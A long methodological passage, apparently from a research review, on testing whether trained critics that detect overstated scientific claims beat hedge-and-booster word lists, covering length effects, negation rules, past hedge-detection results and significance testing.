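The score per word correctly ranks Edit B as stronger than the original, but only because Edit B is two words longer, so its single hedge makes up a smaller share of the words. By raw count, the two are tied.

A threshold of −0.11 would classify all three sentences correctly but fail on "The drug may reduce migraine frequency in adults with chronic migraine." That claim is narrower than the original, but it has 11 words and scores −0.091, higher than Edit B. Adding words has the opposite effect when a claim contains a booster. Adding "and children" to Edit A lowers its score from +0.125 to +0.100, as if the claim had become more cautious.

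*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* excludes explanations of fewer than 20 words because scores for very short texts are unstable. All three migraine sentences are shorter than that, as are many of the one-sentence conclusions that critics have to judge.

Raw counts have a different fault, which is that they tend to rise with the length of the text. In the passages that doctors rewrote, Zhou and colleagues counted 6,990 listed terms before editing and 10,381 after, a rise of 49%. But the passages also grew by 43%, from an average of 3.8 words per section of a note to 5.45, so the rate hardly changed, at about 2.9 terms per 100 words before and 3.0 after.

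Length needs its own control, whichever formula the baseline uses. The easiest control is a detector that uses only the word count. If it does well on the test claims, the edits have changed length in a predictable way, and both the critic and the word list may be benefiting from that. One can then compare the detectors on pairs of equal length, or add length to the logistic regression and see how much the cues still contribute. Quensel and colleagues computed both raw counts and rates because one of their datasets had much longer texts than the other.

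When a critic judges whole paragraphs, the baseline also needs a way to combine sentence scores. Shao and Sourati found that averaging reduced the differences between abstracts, because many neutral sentences outweighed a few uncertain ones, so they used each abstract's least certain sentence instead. For overstatement, the equivalent is the highest-scoring sentence, since one inflated claim is enough to mislead.

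### Setting the threshold

The threshold should be chosen using only the training claims. Choosing whichever threshold scores best on the test claims partly fits accidents of those claims, which makes the baseline look too strong and the critic too weak. Islam and colleagues tried a range of thresholds for how closely a phrase had to resemble a listed discourse marker, and got the highest F1 between 0.78 and 0.81. They don't mention using separate sentences for tuning, so their published scores may be slightly too high.

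Batalo and colleagues were more careful, setting aside a fifth of their sentences for testing and tuning their trained classifiers by cross-validation on the rest. If the dataset contains edited claims, both versions of a claim should also be on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a bag-of-words classifier that has learned to associate "migraine" with a sound original in training may misclassify the strengthened version as sound in the test.

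### How word lists misread text

A word list can give the wrong answer even when it contains the right words. Chen's recent study tries to show how much this matters, using 85 interviews, including 35 with the investor Ray Dalio. Chen first counted negative words such as "crisis" and boosters such as "absolutely" in each month's interviews. For Dalio, the two counts had a correlation of 0.851 over 21 months, which suggests that he sounded most certain when he was most pessimistic. Chen then had a language model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, label every sentence as positive, negative or neutral, and as emphatic, hedged or neutral. The correlation between negative and emphatic sentences was 0.206, too low to distinguish from zero with so few months.

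The scoring formula probably explains part of the drop, which Chen attributes to misread words. As printed, the formula divides a month's total count by the average length of its interviews, when it should divide by their combined length. A month with five similar interviews therefore scores five times as high as a month with one. This happens for both negative words and boosters, which is enough to make their scores rise and fall together. It would also help explain why hedges had an equally strong correlation with negative words (0.868), and why Hyland's lists gave almost the same result as Chen's (0.820). The language model's scores were shares of sentences, so the number of interviews did not inflate them.

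The sentence-level results don't depend on that formula and are better evidence of misreading. Chen's list flagged 547 of Dalio's sentences as highly certain. The language model labelled 135 of them hedged and 88 neutral, or 41% in total. But no human labelled the sentences. Chen's only check was to have a second model, GPT-5.4, label ten samples of 100 sentences. Chen then compared the correlations that each model produced, not whether the two agreed on individual sentences. The 41% is therefore a rate of disagreement between the list and the model, and the list's true error rate could be higher or lower.

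Chen sorts the errors into three kinds, and the examples are convincing without any labels. One kind is negation. Dalio says he can be fairly confident of some things but "never absolutely totally confident". The list counts "never" and "absolutely" as boosters, as well as the "certain" in an earlier phrase, "not the certain bets", so an admission of doubt scores +3.

Another problem is that some words have multiple meanings. Dalio remarks that someone with "a certain body" can maybe get more muscular "to a certain degree", and maybe can't. The list counts "certain" as a booster both times, although here it means "particular". Chen presents this as a hedged sentence that the list scores as confident. But "maybe" also occurs twice and is on Chen's own list of hedges, so subtracting hedges from boosters would give zero. Some of the error therefore comes from counting only boosters.

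The third kind is missing categories. Words like "almost" and "sort of" weaken whatever follows them, but neither of Chen's lists included them, and simple counting cannot let one word reduce the value of another.

### What negation and scope rules repair

Simple rules can fix many of these errors. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* ignores a cue if one of the three words before it is a negation such as "not" or "never". Islam and colleagues instead count a booster as a hedge when it follows "not" or "without", since "not sure" expresses doubt. In Dalio's sentence about confidence, if "never" counts as a negation and not as a booster, ignoring negated cues changes the score from +3 to 0, while reversing them changes it to −2. Reversing them is closer to what he meant, though Islam and colleagues' rule would need "never" added to its negations.

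A fixed three-word window also causes errors. In the invented sentence "The headaches did not return and clearly the drug helped", "not" is close enough to cancel "clearly", although it applies only to "return". A scope rule avoids this by using the sentence's grammar to find which words the negation covers. It can also prevent a "may" in one half of a sentence from being counted as a hedge on a claim in the other half.

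Grammar can also distinguish between the meanings of some words. Islam and colleagues count "appear" as a hedge only when it introduces a further statement about its subject. Under that rule, "appear" should count as a hedge in "the cells appear resistant" but not in "the larvae appear two days late", if the software parses both sentences correctly.

Rules of this kind still make many errors. Islam and colleagues tested theirs on 3,000 interview sentences that three researchers had labelled. Against the majority's labels, recall was 88.3% but precision was only 32.1%. When they counted a sentence as hedged if at least one researcher had marked it, precision rose to 57.6% and recall fell to 64.9%. The program flagged the same sentences both times, about 680, so the scores changed only because the labelling standard did. Some of the apparent false alarms under the majority standard were sentences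 that one researcher had marked as hedged.

### How a weak list flatters the critic

Each of these defects tends to lower the baseline's score and widen the critic's lead by the same amount. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) got very different results from two ways of using hedges to predict certainty, so a low score from one poor implementation is weak evidence that hedges are uninformative.

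Researchers can easily mishandle ties when they score a word list. Suppose a test has 100 pairs, each an original and its strengthened version, and the detector has to pick the stronger one. The edits change a listed cue in 60 pairs, and the word list gets all of those right. In the other 40, both versions have the same raw count. If the researcher counts ties as errors, the list scores 60%. Breaking ties at random, which any detector forced to choose could do, raises its score to 80% on average. A critic that scores 85% therefore leads by 25 points under the first rule and by 5 under the second.

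The best way to keep the baseline fair is to settle the lists, rules and treatment of ties before anyone sees the critic's score, and to publish them with the result. It also helps to read a sample of the baseline's errors on the training claims. If many of them occur because the list lacks "proves" or the rules ignore "not", the baseline isn't ready for the comparison.

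## How close have word lists come to trained models?

A good list of hedges has usually scored within about ten points of a trained model at finding hedged sentences in scientific prose, and has sometimes scored higher. Poor lists have trailed by much more. The gap also tends to be wider when the task is to rate how certain a claim sounds, or to judge whether an ambiguous word is used in the sense for which it was listed.

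None of these tests involved a critic trained on strengthened claims, so they are evidence only by analogy. Many are also old. The trained models of the 2000s were simple classifiers that relied mostly on individual words, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The tests are more useful for showing how much the result depends on the choice of word list.

### A list of 14 strings

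In *The Language of Bioscience* (2004), Light, Qiu and Srinivasan labelled sentences from abstracts on gene regulation, Crohn's disease and turmeric as speculative or definite. While labelling the gene-regulation abstracts, Light noted 14 strings that marked speculation, including "suggest", "may", "putative" and "further investigation". Their simple detector flags any sentence that contains one of these strings. Because it matches parts of words, "likely" also catches "unlikely", which makes one of the 14 strings redundant.

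The trained model was a support vector machine (SVM), here a classifier that learns a weight for each word. Light and colleagues tested it by cross-validation. The F1 values below are calculated from their precision and recall, and all figures are percentages.

| Sentences | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last two of each abstract | Word list | 55 | 80 | 65 | 87 |
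| Last two of each abstract | SVM | 71 | 39 | 50 | 85 |
| Last two of each abstract | Always "definite" | n/a | 0 | n/a | 82 |
| Whole abstracts | Word list | 55 | 79 | 65 | 95 |
| Whole abstracts | SVM | 84 | 39 | 53 | 92 |
| Whole abstracts | Always "definite" | n/a | 0 | n/a | 89 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Light and colleagues excluded the gene-regulation abstracts when testing the list, because the list was drawn from them, but included them when testing the other two methods. Their published counts allow a partial correction. On the sentences used to test the list, always answering "definite" would score about 84% for the last two sentences and 93.5% for whole abstracts. The list therefore beats that baseline by about 3 points and 1.5 points, instead of the 5 and 6 implied by the table. Its whole-abstract scores are also based on only 48 speculative sentences.

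The list found twice as many of the speculative sentences as the SVM did, but nearly half of the list's flags were wrong. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference. The SVM's recall may be low partly because Light and colleagues used its default settings. A lower threshold would have found more speculative sentences but lowered precision somewhat.

The list also scored close to the limit set by disagreement between annotators. When one annotator's labels were treated as correct, the other's F1 was 73 on gene-regulation abstracts. For a pair who labelled Crohn's abstracts, it was 67, compared with 65 for the list. The annotators also tried to separate high speculation from low, but on the gene-regulation abstracts they agreed barely more often than chance (kappa 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). So the experiment can't show whether a list grades speculation well, because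 there were no reliable grades to compare it with.

A sentence's position in the abstract also helped predict whether it was speculative. In the gene-regulation abstracts, 57% of final sentences were speculative, compared with 6% of sentences before the last two. Flagging only the final sentence of each abstract would give an F1 of about 51, close to the SVM's scores on the pooled data. Neither tested method used position, but a model that reads whole abstracts could.

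### The same list on fruit-fly papers

In Medlock and Briscoe's *Weakly Supervised Learning for Hedge Classification in Scientific Literature* (2007), the list did much worse on full papers about fruit-fly genetics. The test set had 1,537 sentences, 380 of them speculative.

Their trained model needed little hand labelling. Its initial training data were about 6,400 sentences containing "suggest" or "likely", which they treated as speculative, and about 7,500 others from which they had removed the speculative sentences they could find. The model then classified 300,000 unlabelled sentences, repeatedly adding the ones it classified with the most confidence to its training data.

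Medlock and Briscoe compared the methods by break-even point, the value of precision and recall at the threshold where the two are equal. The learned model reached about 0.76 and the word list 0.60.

The 0.60 is hard to interpret, because a detector that outputs only yes or no has no threshold to adjust. Kilicoglu and Bergler (2008), in *Recognizing speculative language in biomedical research articles*, ran the same list on the same sentences and got a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.40. These average about 0.60, which may be where the figure comes from, but F1, which penalizes the imbalance, is 0.53. If exactly 380 sentences had to be flagged, and random picks made up the list's shortfall, precision and recall would both be about 0.48. The learned model's lead is 16 points on the published figures and could be as much as 28.

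Recall had halved, from about 80% on abstracts to 40%. One reason is that the list omits some ordinary hedges, including "might", "seems" and "probably", which were among the 15 words most indicative of speculation in the learned model. Medlock and Briscoe also defined hedges more broadly, to include open questions and statements that something is unknown, which often contain no typical hedge word.

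The learned model also made errors on those sentences. It missed statements such as "There is no clear evidence for cytochrome c release during apoptosis" because it treated each word separately and so couldn't detect that "no" reverses "clear evidence". It also wrongly flagged a sentence saying that subcomponents "can be localized" within a neural system, although the sentence reports an observation. Medlock and Briscoe note that almost the same sentence with "could" would probably be speculative.

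This trained model was close to a weighted word list, since it scored each sentence by its five most hedge-like words. The model's top 15 words also included "Taken", "Together", "findings" and "observations", presumably because authors often write "Taken together, these findings suggest". These four words aren't hedges and predict the label only because they tend to appear near hedges, which makes them similar to edit artifacts.

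### What a better list adds

Kilicoglu and Bergler also built a much stronger list. They started with 63 hedges from Hyland's work on scientific writing, then added synonyms and related nouns from two electronic dictionaries. The final list had 190 entries, including some words that express certainty.

Each hedge has a weight from 1 to 5, set mostly by hand. "May" and "might" get 5, "could" gets 3 and "supposition" gets 2. The weights then change with grammar. "Appear" gains a point in "appear to affect fitness" and loses one when it means "come into sight". Words of certainty such as "prove" and "clear" count towards speculation only when they are negated. A sentence's score is the sum of its weights.

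They tested this system on the fruit-fly sentences and on 1,087 sentences from four bioinformatics papers. The last row gives the break-even points they quote for a trained classifier by György Szarvas, which also used outside dictionaries. A break-even point is the F1 at the threshold where precision equals recall, so the rows are roughly comparable.

| Method | Fruit-fly papers | Bioinformatics papers |
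|---|---|---|
| Light's 14 strings | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Top 15 words from the learned model | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 190 entries and grammar, score of 1 or more | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 190 entries and grammar, score of 3 or more | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Szarvas's trained classifier | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Most of the improvement over the 14 strings appears at the lowest threshold, where a single weak cue is enough. It therefore seems to come mainly from covering more hedges, along with the grammar rules. Requiring stronger or more numerous cues added another 6 points on one set and 9 on the other. The finished system equalled the trained classifier on the fruit-fly papers and beat it by 6 points on the bioinformatics papers. Kilicoglu and Bergler chose the threshold of 3 from the test results, but it was the best on both sets, so this probably inflates the system's scores only slightly.

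(Their summary of break-even points also gives 0.76 for the 15-word list. That figure appears to belong to Medlock and Briscoe's learned model. The list itself had a recall of only 0.43 on the fruit-fly papers.)

Kilicoglu and Bergler also tried calculating the weights from 521 labelled sentences instead of setting them by hand. The break-even point fell from 0.85 to 0.80 on the fruit-fly papers and from 0.82 to 0.70 on the others. Rare hedges caused part of the drop. "Speculate", for example, got a low weight because it seldom occurred in the training sentences, even though every sentence that contained it was speculative. A baseline with few training claims may therefore perform better with weights set by hand than with learned ones.

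Their total score seems to measure how tentative a sentence is, and their examples suggest it does so reasonably well. But they tested it only against yes-or-no labels, so it's unclear how well the scores match readers' sense of a claim's strength. The system still made some simple errors, such as treating "could" as a hedge in "we could not find" and missing the uncertainty in "Little was known".

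### Lists on new papers

The CoNLL-2010 competition produced another close result. *A Baseline Approach for Detecting Sentences Containing Uncertainty* (Tjong Kim Sang) weighted each word by the share of its training occurrences that were part of a hedge cue, and scored each sentence by its highest-weighted word. Its F1 was 80.2 on the biomedical papers and 54.4 on Wikipedia, about six points behind the winner on both.

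After the deadline, Tjong Kim Sang also gave weights to pairs of adjacent words and chose a separate threshold for each kind of text. The biomedical score rose to 82.0. The Wikipedia score rose to 62.8, so a table of weighted words and word pairs scored higher than the best official entry, which had 60.2. Some of the Wikipedia gain probably came from the new threshold.

These word weights did worse on the competition's new papers than cross-validation had suggested. Velldal saw the same drop in the classifier that looked at one word at a time:

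| Method | F1 in cross-validation | F1 on new papers | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tjong Kim Sang's single-word weights | 88.8 | 80.2 | 8.6 |
| Velldal's one-word classifier | 88.7 | 79.4 | 9.3 |
| Velldal's classifier with neighbouring words | 91.2 | 86.5 | 4.7 |

Using the neighbouring words raised the score by 2.5 points in cross-validation and by about 7 points on the new papers. The training sentences came mostly from abstracts, while the new test used full papers. Ambiguous words may be less likely to be hedges in full papers, which could explain why the one-word classifier's precision fell from 91% to 78%.

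The extra context helped Velldal's classifier decide whether a familiar word was hedging, but it did not help the classifier find new hedge words. In an error analysis, the classifier never recognized a cue unless some form of that word had been a cue in its training data.

Kilicoglu and Bergler's list, by contrast, carried over to new papers better than a trained classifier did, probably because of where its weights came from. Velldal and Tjong Kim Sang learned theirs from the training text, whereas Kilicoglu and Bergler took their best weights mainly from a linguist's account of hedging. When Kilicoglu and Bergler learned the weights from data, their system also lost 10 points between the two sets of papers. A learned list can therefore look closer to a trained model on a random split of one dataset than it would be on new text.

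### Rating how certain a finding sounds

*Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* sets a harder task than spotting hedged sentences. Pei and Jurgens had annotators rate the certainty of scientific findings from abstracts and news stories on a six-point scale. These ratings come closer to measuring claim strength, but they still don't take the evidence into account.

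Their results look contradictory. The number of hedges in a finding had a correlation of 0.55 in size with its rated certainty, with more hedges going with less certainty. Yet a regression that gave each hedge word its own weight had a correlation of about zero with the ratings of the test findings:

| Model | Full test set | Randomly chosen findings |
|---|---|---|
| Weight per hedge word | −0.02 | −0.02 |
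| Bag of words | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| SciBERT | 0.63 | 0.57 |

SciBERT is a language model trained on scientific papers. The bag of words also included two- and three-word phrases, with 40,000 features in all.

The way Pei and Jurgens chose the findings explains part of the contradiction. They picked the first 1,000 so that 50% had no listed hedge, 35% had one and 15% had two or more. They later added 400 findings that an early model was unsure about and 200 chosen at random. The test set consisted of the random findings and a tenth of the rest, so more than half of it was a random sample. Pei and Jurgens attribute the regression's failure on that sample largely to how few findings contain a hedge.

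Fewer hedges do mean a lower correlation, because there is less variation for the ratings to follow. Suppose that each hedge lowers the rating by the same amount in any sample, and that everything else affecting the ratings varies equally. If the hedge count has variance $v$ and correlation $r$ with certainty in one sample, then in a sample with variance $v'$ the correlation $r'$ satisfies

$$r'^2 = \frac{v' r^2}{v' r^2 + v(1-r^2)}.$$

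This estimate assumes that the correlation in the first 1,000 findings is 0.55 and counts "two or more" hedges as two, which puts $v$ at about 0.53. If only one finding in ten had a hedge, and none had more than one, $v'$ would be 0.09 and the correlation would fall to 0.26, which is still above zero. With about 200 findings, chance would usually move the result by no more than 0.14 either way.

Sparse features probably also made the predictions worse. A finding with no listed hedge has a zero for every feature, so all such findings get the same prediction. The predictions for the rest depend on the weights of individual words, many of which may occur in only a few training findings. One or two unusual ratings could then give a rare hedge a misleading weight. Pei and Jurgens used ridge regression, which reduces this problem by shrinking the weights towards zero, but they kept its default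 settings.

Even together, these explanations seem too weak. A word as common as "may" should have got a sensible weight, and the full test set included some of the findings chosen for their hedges. The bag of words used the same kind of regression on the same training findings and scored 0.55. A mistake in the code that counted the hedges would explain −0.02 more simply. Pei and Jurgens released their data and code, so someone could check. They don't report the correlation of the plain hedge count on the test findings, which would be the most useful figure to add.

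Until someone does that, the bag of words is the safer comparison. SciBERT outperforms it by only 0.08 (0.13 on the random findings), but outperforms the hedge regression by 0.65.

Individual findings show more convincingly why counting hedges is a poor measure of certainty. "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" contains no listed hedge, but the annotators gave it 1.5 for certainty. They gave 4.0 to another finding that contains four listed hedges. Two of the four were the "apparent" in the apparent contact angle of a liquid, which is a physical quantity, and a third was the "rather" in "rather than".

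Hedges also differ in what they make uncertain. Ratings were much lower when a hedge cast doubt on whether an effect exists, but differed little when it cast doubt on an exact number.

### When every sentence contains a listed word

Batalo and colleagues recently ran a comparison that included people. Each of their 1,270 sentences contains one of 26 adjectives, and the task is to decide whether the adjective is used promotionally, which they call "hype".

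Every sentence contains a listed adjective, so a plain list lookup would flag them all. Its results would match those of the detector in the first row below, which labels every sentence "hype". Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for hype and non-hype, so a detector that never recognizes one class can score at most 50%. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 for hype | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
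| Always "hype" | 72.2 | 83.8 | 41.9 |
| SVM on a bag of words | 77.6 | 85.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, stricter prompt | 67.5 | 76.9 | 61.0 |
| Two researchers, average | 76.7 | 82.4 | 73.0 |
| DistilBERT, trained on the labels | 85.8 | 90.3 | 82.1 |
| BERT, trained on the labels | 86.2 | 90.9 | 81.2 |

The plain lookup has a higher F1 for hype than the two researchers and is only two points behind the SVM. It does poorly on macro F1 because it never identifies a use that isn't hype.

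A fairer lookup would give each adjective its most common label. Batalo and colleagues don't report one, but their counts allow a rough estimate. "Novel" and "first" are usually not promotional, and labeling just those two words as non-promotional would correct 29 of the 1,270 sentences. That would raise accuracy to about 74.5%, and doing the same for any other adjective that is usually not promotional would raise it further. The SVM would then be at most about three points ahead of the lookup. BERT is nearly nine points ahead of the SVM, or around 22 sentences on a test set of about 254.

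BERT's lead came from fine-tuning the language model on labelled examples. When Batalo and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only a final classification layer, accuracy was 72.1%, no better than always answering "hype".

BERT's lead over the two researchers comes partly from its training on one team's conventions. The researchers had only a short definition of hype, while BERT learned from examples labeled under detailed guidelines. Some of those guidelines are almost mechanical. An adjective counts as hype if an intensifier strengthens it, as in "truly novel", or if the writer joins it to another candidate adjective. Even the annotators often disagreed before they discussed the rules, with kappas between 0.30 and 0.52. A critic trained on one rewriter's edits could have a similar advantage over a person who has never seen them.

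GPT-4o mini also worked without the guidelines. With the broader of two prompts, its accuracy was 83.3% on adjectives of novelty but only 48.3% on adjectives of rigour, mainly because it missed most of the promotional uses. It is a small model from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### The lack of a direct comparison

A search found no published comparison between a word list and a critic trained on strengthened claims, although one may exist. The closest results each cover only part of the question.

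Kwon tested a word-list checker on AI rewrites, which are close to the kind of text at issue here. On a blind test collection, the complete checker had a precision of 0.34 and an estimated recall of 0.33. Of the 12 known misses that Kwon traced, ten were failures of the word list on sentences that the checker had correctly matched with their sources, which suggests that a longer list would help. These figures cover only a word-list checker, so they don't show the gap between word lists and trained models.

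Thelwall used a language model to judge hedges, boosters and overall claim strength, then compared the three. Average strength was highest in the formal sciences, and the two journals with the fewest hedged articles covered mathematics and electronics. Wording may not explain the strength scores, however, because Thelwall notes that the model may be using the topic as an indirect cue, for instance by treating mathematical results as certain. The measures also aren't independent, since the same model made every judgment.

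James and colleagues trained a model to score how overstated a claim is, from 0 to 1, using text and images from the paper as evidence. Scoring the same claims with a good word list would come much closer to a direct test of word lists against trained models than any of the hedge experiments.

Those experiments could understate or overstate how well a list would detect overstatement. A list could do even better on edits that mostly swap cues than it does on natural hedging, where many cues are ambiguous, but it could do little better than chance on edits that mostly change scope or causation. Researchers therefore have to measure the gap between lists and trained models on the critic's own test claims.

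## What does a small or a large gap show?

A critic's lead over a word list shows very little by itself, because it averages over pairs in which the edit changes a listed cue and pairs in which it doesn't. Critics that work quite differently can have the same average. The critic's accuracy on the pairs without a changed cue is much more informative.

### A lead of 1.7 points

Take an invented test of 1,000 pairs, each consisting of an original claim and its strengthened version. The detector has to pick the strengthened one. In 850 pairs the edit changes a listed cue, and the word list is right on 98% of those. The other 150 are cue-free pairs, whose two versions contain the same listed hedges and boosters. The original migraine claim and Edit B, which adds "and children", are one example. The list can only guess on these, so its expected accuracy is

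$$0.85 \times 0.98 + 0.15 \times 0.5 = 0.908.$$

A critic scores 92.5% on the same test and so leads by 1.7 points. At least two very different critics could do this:

- A copying critic gives the same answer as the list whenever a cue changes, so it gets 833 of those 850 pairs right. To reach 925 in total, it needs 92 of the 150 cue-free pairs, or 61%.
- A uniform critic judges equally well everywhere. It gets about 786 of the 850 pairs right and 139 of the 150 cue-free pairs, or 92.5% of each.

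A critic that scores 92.5% overall could have any accuracy from 50% to 100% on the cue-free pairs. If it made no errors on the other 850 pairs, it would need to get only 75 of the 150 cue-free pairs right, which is what guessing gives. It could also get every cue-free pair right and make 75 errors on the rest.

Measuring cue-free accuracy directly makes the two critics easy to tell apart. With 150 pairs, their accuracies differ by 31 points, and the 95% margin of error is about 8 points for the copying critic and 4 for the uniform one.

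The copying critic's 61% is better than chance, but the critic may not be judging claim strength at all. A pair that is cue-free by one list can still contain cue words that the list lacks. Suppose that 34 of the 150 edits add a missing booster, such as "formally prove". A critic that recognizes those boosters and guesses on the other 116 pairs would get 34 + 58 = 92 right on average, which is 61%, so a slightly longer word list would explain its whole lead over chance.

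Even a carefully built list will probably miss some cues. Kwon added forty terms to a list of hedges and attributions to catch phrasings it had missed, and recall on those phrasings rose from 25% to 92%. The expanded list's recall was 14% on a second set of similar phrasings written afterwards. It's therefore worth running a bag-of-words model on the cue-free pairs before giving the critic credit for them.

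A low score on these pairs is also hard to interpret without a human comparison, because changes in scope may be harder to spot than changes in hedging. If careful readers get 95% of the cue-free pairs right and the critic gets 61%, the critic is missing differences that people can see. If the readers also get about 61%, the edits are probably too subtle, or the labels too unreliable, for the pairs to be very useful.

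### How the mix of pairs sets the gap

Let $q$ be the share of pairs in which a cue changes and $a$ the list's accuracy on them. Let $c_1$ be the critic's accuracy on those same pairs and $c_0$ its accuracy on cue-free pairs. The critic's lead is

$$G = q(c_1 - a) + (1-q)(c_0 - 0.5).$$

With $q = 0.85$ and $a = 0.98$, a flawless critic would lead by only 9.2 points, because the list already scores 90.8%. How often the rewriter changes a cue therefore largely determines how big the gap can get. This is what happens to the same detectors when only that share changes:

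| Pairs with a changed cue | Word list | Copying critic | Uniform critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.6% | 96.2% | 92.5% |
| 85% | 90.8% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 50% | 74.0% | 79.7% | 92.5% |

On the test with the most cue changes, the copying critic looks better than the uniform critic, which scores below the word list. On the test with the fewest cue changes, the uniform critic beats the list by 18.5 points, while the copying critic beats it by less than 6.

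This arithmetic undermines an inference in *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), which studies detectors that try to recognize a language model's false answers from its internal activity. The paper scores them by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random false answer above a random true one. On the HaluEval dataset, a baseline that measures only the word overlap between false and reference answers scores 0.98. The paper flags any detector that scores within 0.05 of the baseline and argues that such a detector is picking up phrasing rather than falsehood. But a perfect detector would score 1.00, which is also within 0.05, so on HaluEval the rule can't distinguish a perfect detector from one that only picks up phrasing. The paper's stronger evidence is that most of the methods fell to near chance on two datasets that don't put the answers in the prompt.

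The ranking of real detectors can also reverse when the mix of test notes changes. Kwon compared the word-list checker with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model acting as a judge. On 44 notes that a memory system had stored, the checker found 95% of the bad ones and the judge found 30%, although the checker also raised more false alarms. On 46 notes with phrasing chosen to be unfamiliar, the checker found 58% and the judge found 92%. Each set had fewer than 30 bad notes, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. A combined score would depend mostly on how many notes came from each set.

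### Significance and shared errors

A lead of 17 pairs in 1,000 could be luck. The usual check is McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs on which both detectors are right or both are wrong. If the critic alone is right on $b$ pairs and the list alone on $c$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

Suppose $b$ is 60 and $c$ is 43. The statistic is 289/103, or about 2.8, which gives a p-value of about 0.09. If the two detectors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time.

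That isn't enough to conclude that the critic is better, but it isn't evidence of a tie either. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains that the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, rises with the number of test items, the size of the difference and how often the models agree. For the split above, reaching 80% power, a common minimum, would take about 2,800 pairs by a standard approximation. An unpaired test, which treats the two sets of answers as unrelated samples, would usually need even more. Across 40 comparisons of language models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired test.

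The list's random guesses also add noise. In 150 coin flips, the number of correct guesses typically varies by 12 either way, not much less than the critic's lead. Researchers should repeat the guesses many times and average the results.

The p-value also doesn't show where the lead comes from, and here it is misleading. The table gives the average split for each of the three kinds of critic, all of which lead by 17 pairs. It assumes that the uniform critic's errors are unrelated to the list's.

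| Critic | Critic alone right | List alone right | McNemar statistic | p-value | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 46 | 29 | 3.9 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| In between | 60 | 43 | 2.8 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Uniform | 85 | 68 | 1.9 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The copying critic has the strongest statistical case for beating the list, precisely because it agrees with the list so often.

The last column measures whether the two detectors make the same errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares image-recognition models with people, adapts Cohen's kappa for this purpose. If $o$ is the share of pairs on which both detectors are right or both are wrong, and $e$ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies, then

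$$\kappa = \frac{o-e}{1-e}.$$

Here $e$ is 0.925 × 0.908 + 0.075 × 0.092, or about 0.847. The copying critic's kappa is only 0.51 because it can't reproduce the result of a coin flip. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that kappa also can't be high when two detectors have very different accuracies. A low value against a weak list therefore shows little.

A simpler check is to count each critic's errors on the 17 pairs where a changed cue made the word list give the wrong answer. The copying critic gets all 17 wrong, and the uniform critic gets about one wrong. Someone should also read those pairs, because even a perfect judge would be marked wrong on a mislabelled pair.

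A critic and a word list can make the same errors without using the same method. *Beyond accuracy* gives the example of two sorting algorithms that work differently but always produce the same output. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, presumably without any of them copying another. Unrelated errors are better evidence that the methods differ, because a critic that copied the list would repeat its mistakes.

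Two methods can get the same number of cases right without getting the same cases right. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested how well language models find the step at which an AI agent's failed run went wrong. On the AFTraj dataset, they compared GPT-4.1 with a simple word-based classifier that read one step at a time and so couldn't check a step against the rest of the run. Each was right on 82 of 163 failures, but only 36 of those were the same. That gives a kappa of about −0.13, which means slightly less overlap than expected by chance.

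The tie between the word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 depended on the mix of errors in the test. The classifier was right on 65.7% of the errors that researchers had inserted, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1. On the errors that agents had made on their own, the classifier was right on 20.0% and GPT-4.1 on 54.5%. The two differences cancelled because about two-thirds of the test cases were inserted errors.

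### The case that the critic learned a shortcut

A word list is an extreme kind of partial-input baseline, a model that researchers give only part of the information the task should require. If such a model still does well, the labels are partly predictable without the missing information. The best-known examples come from natural language inference, where the task is to label whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither.

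Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model on the hypotheses alone. It beat always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets, and on one it beat the best published system, scoring 86.6% against 80.6%. The largest relative gains were on datasets where people had written each hypothesis to fit a given label. On SNLI, the most prominent of these, the model scored 69.0%, while the most common label accounted for 34.3%. Synthetic strengthening also produces sentences to fit a label, so their wording is likely to reveal the label too.

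Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67.0% on SNLI with a classifier that saw only the hypothesis and used little more than a bag of words. They labeled the test examples it got right "Easy" and those it got wrong "Hard". The best of three full models, which also saw the premise, scored 93.4% on the Easy examples and 72.7% on the Hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The drop fits that conclusion, but Hard examples may be hard for other reasons too, and a model that used only the hypothesis, in the way the simple classifier does, would score far below 72.7% on them.

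Fact-checking gives a closer parallel, because annotators created many of the false claims in the FEVER dataset by altering other claims. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that BERT scored 61.7% from the claims alone, about 8 points behind a leading system that also read the evidence. Negations often revealed the label. When "did not" appeared in a training claim, the label was "refuted" 83% of the time. World knowledge seems to have contributed less, since replacing a simpler model's pretrained word representations with random ones lowered its score only from 57.3% to 54.1%.

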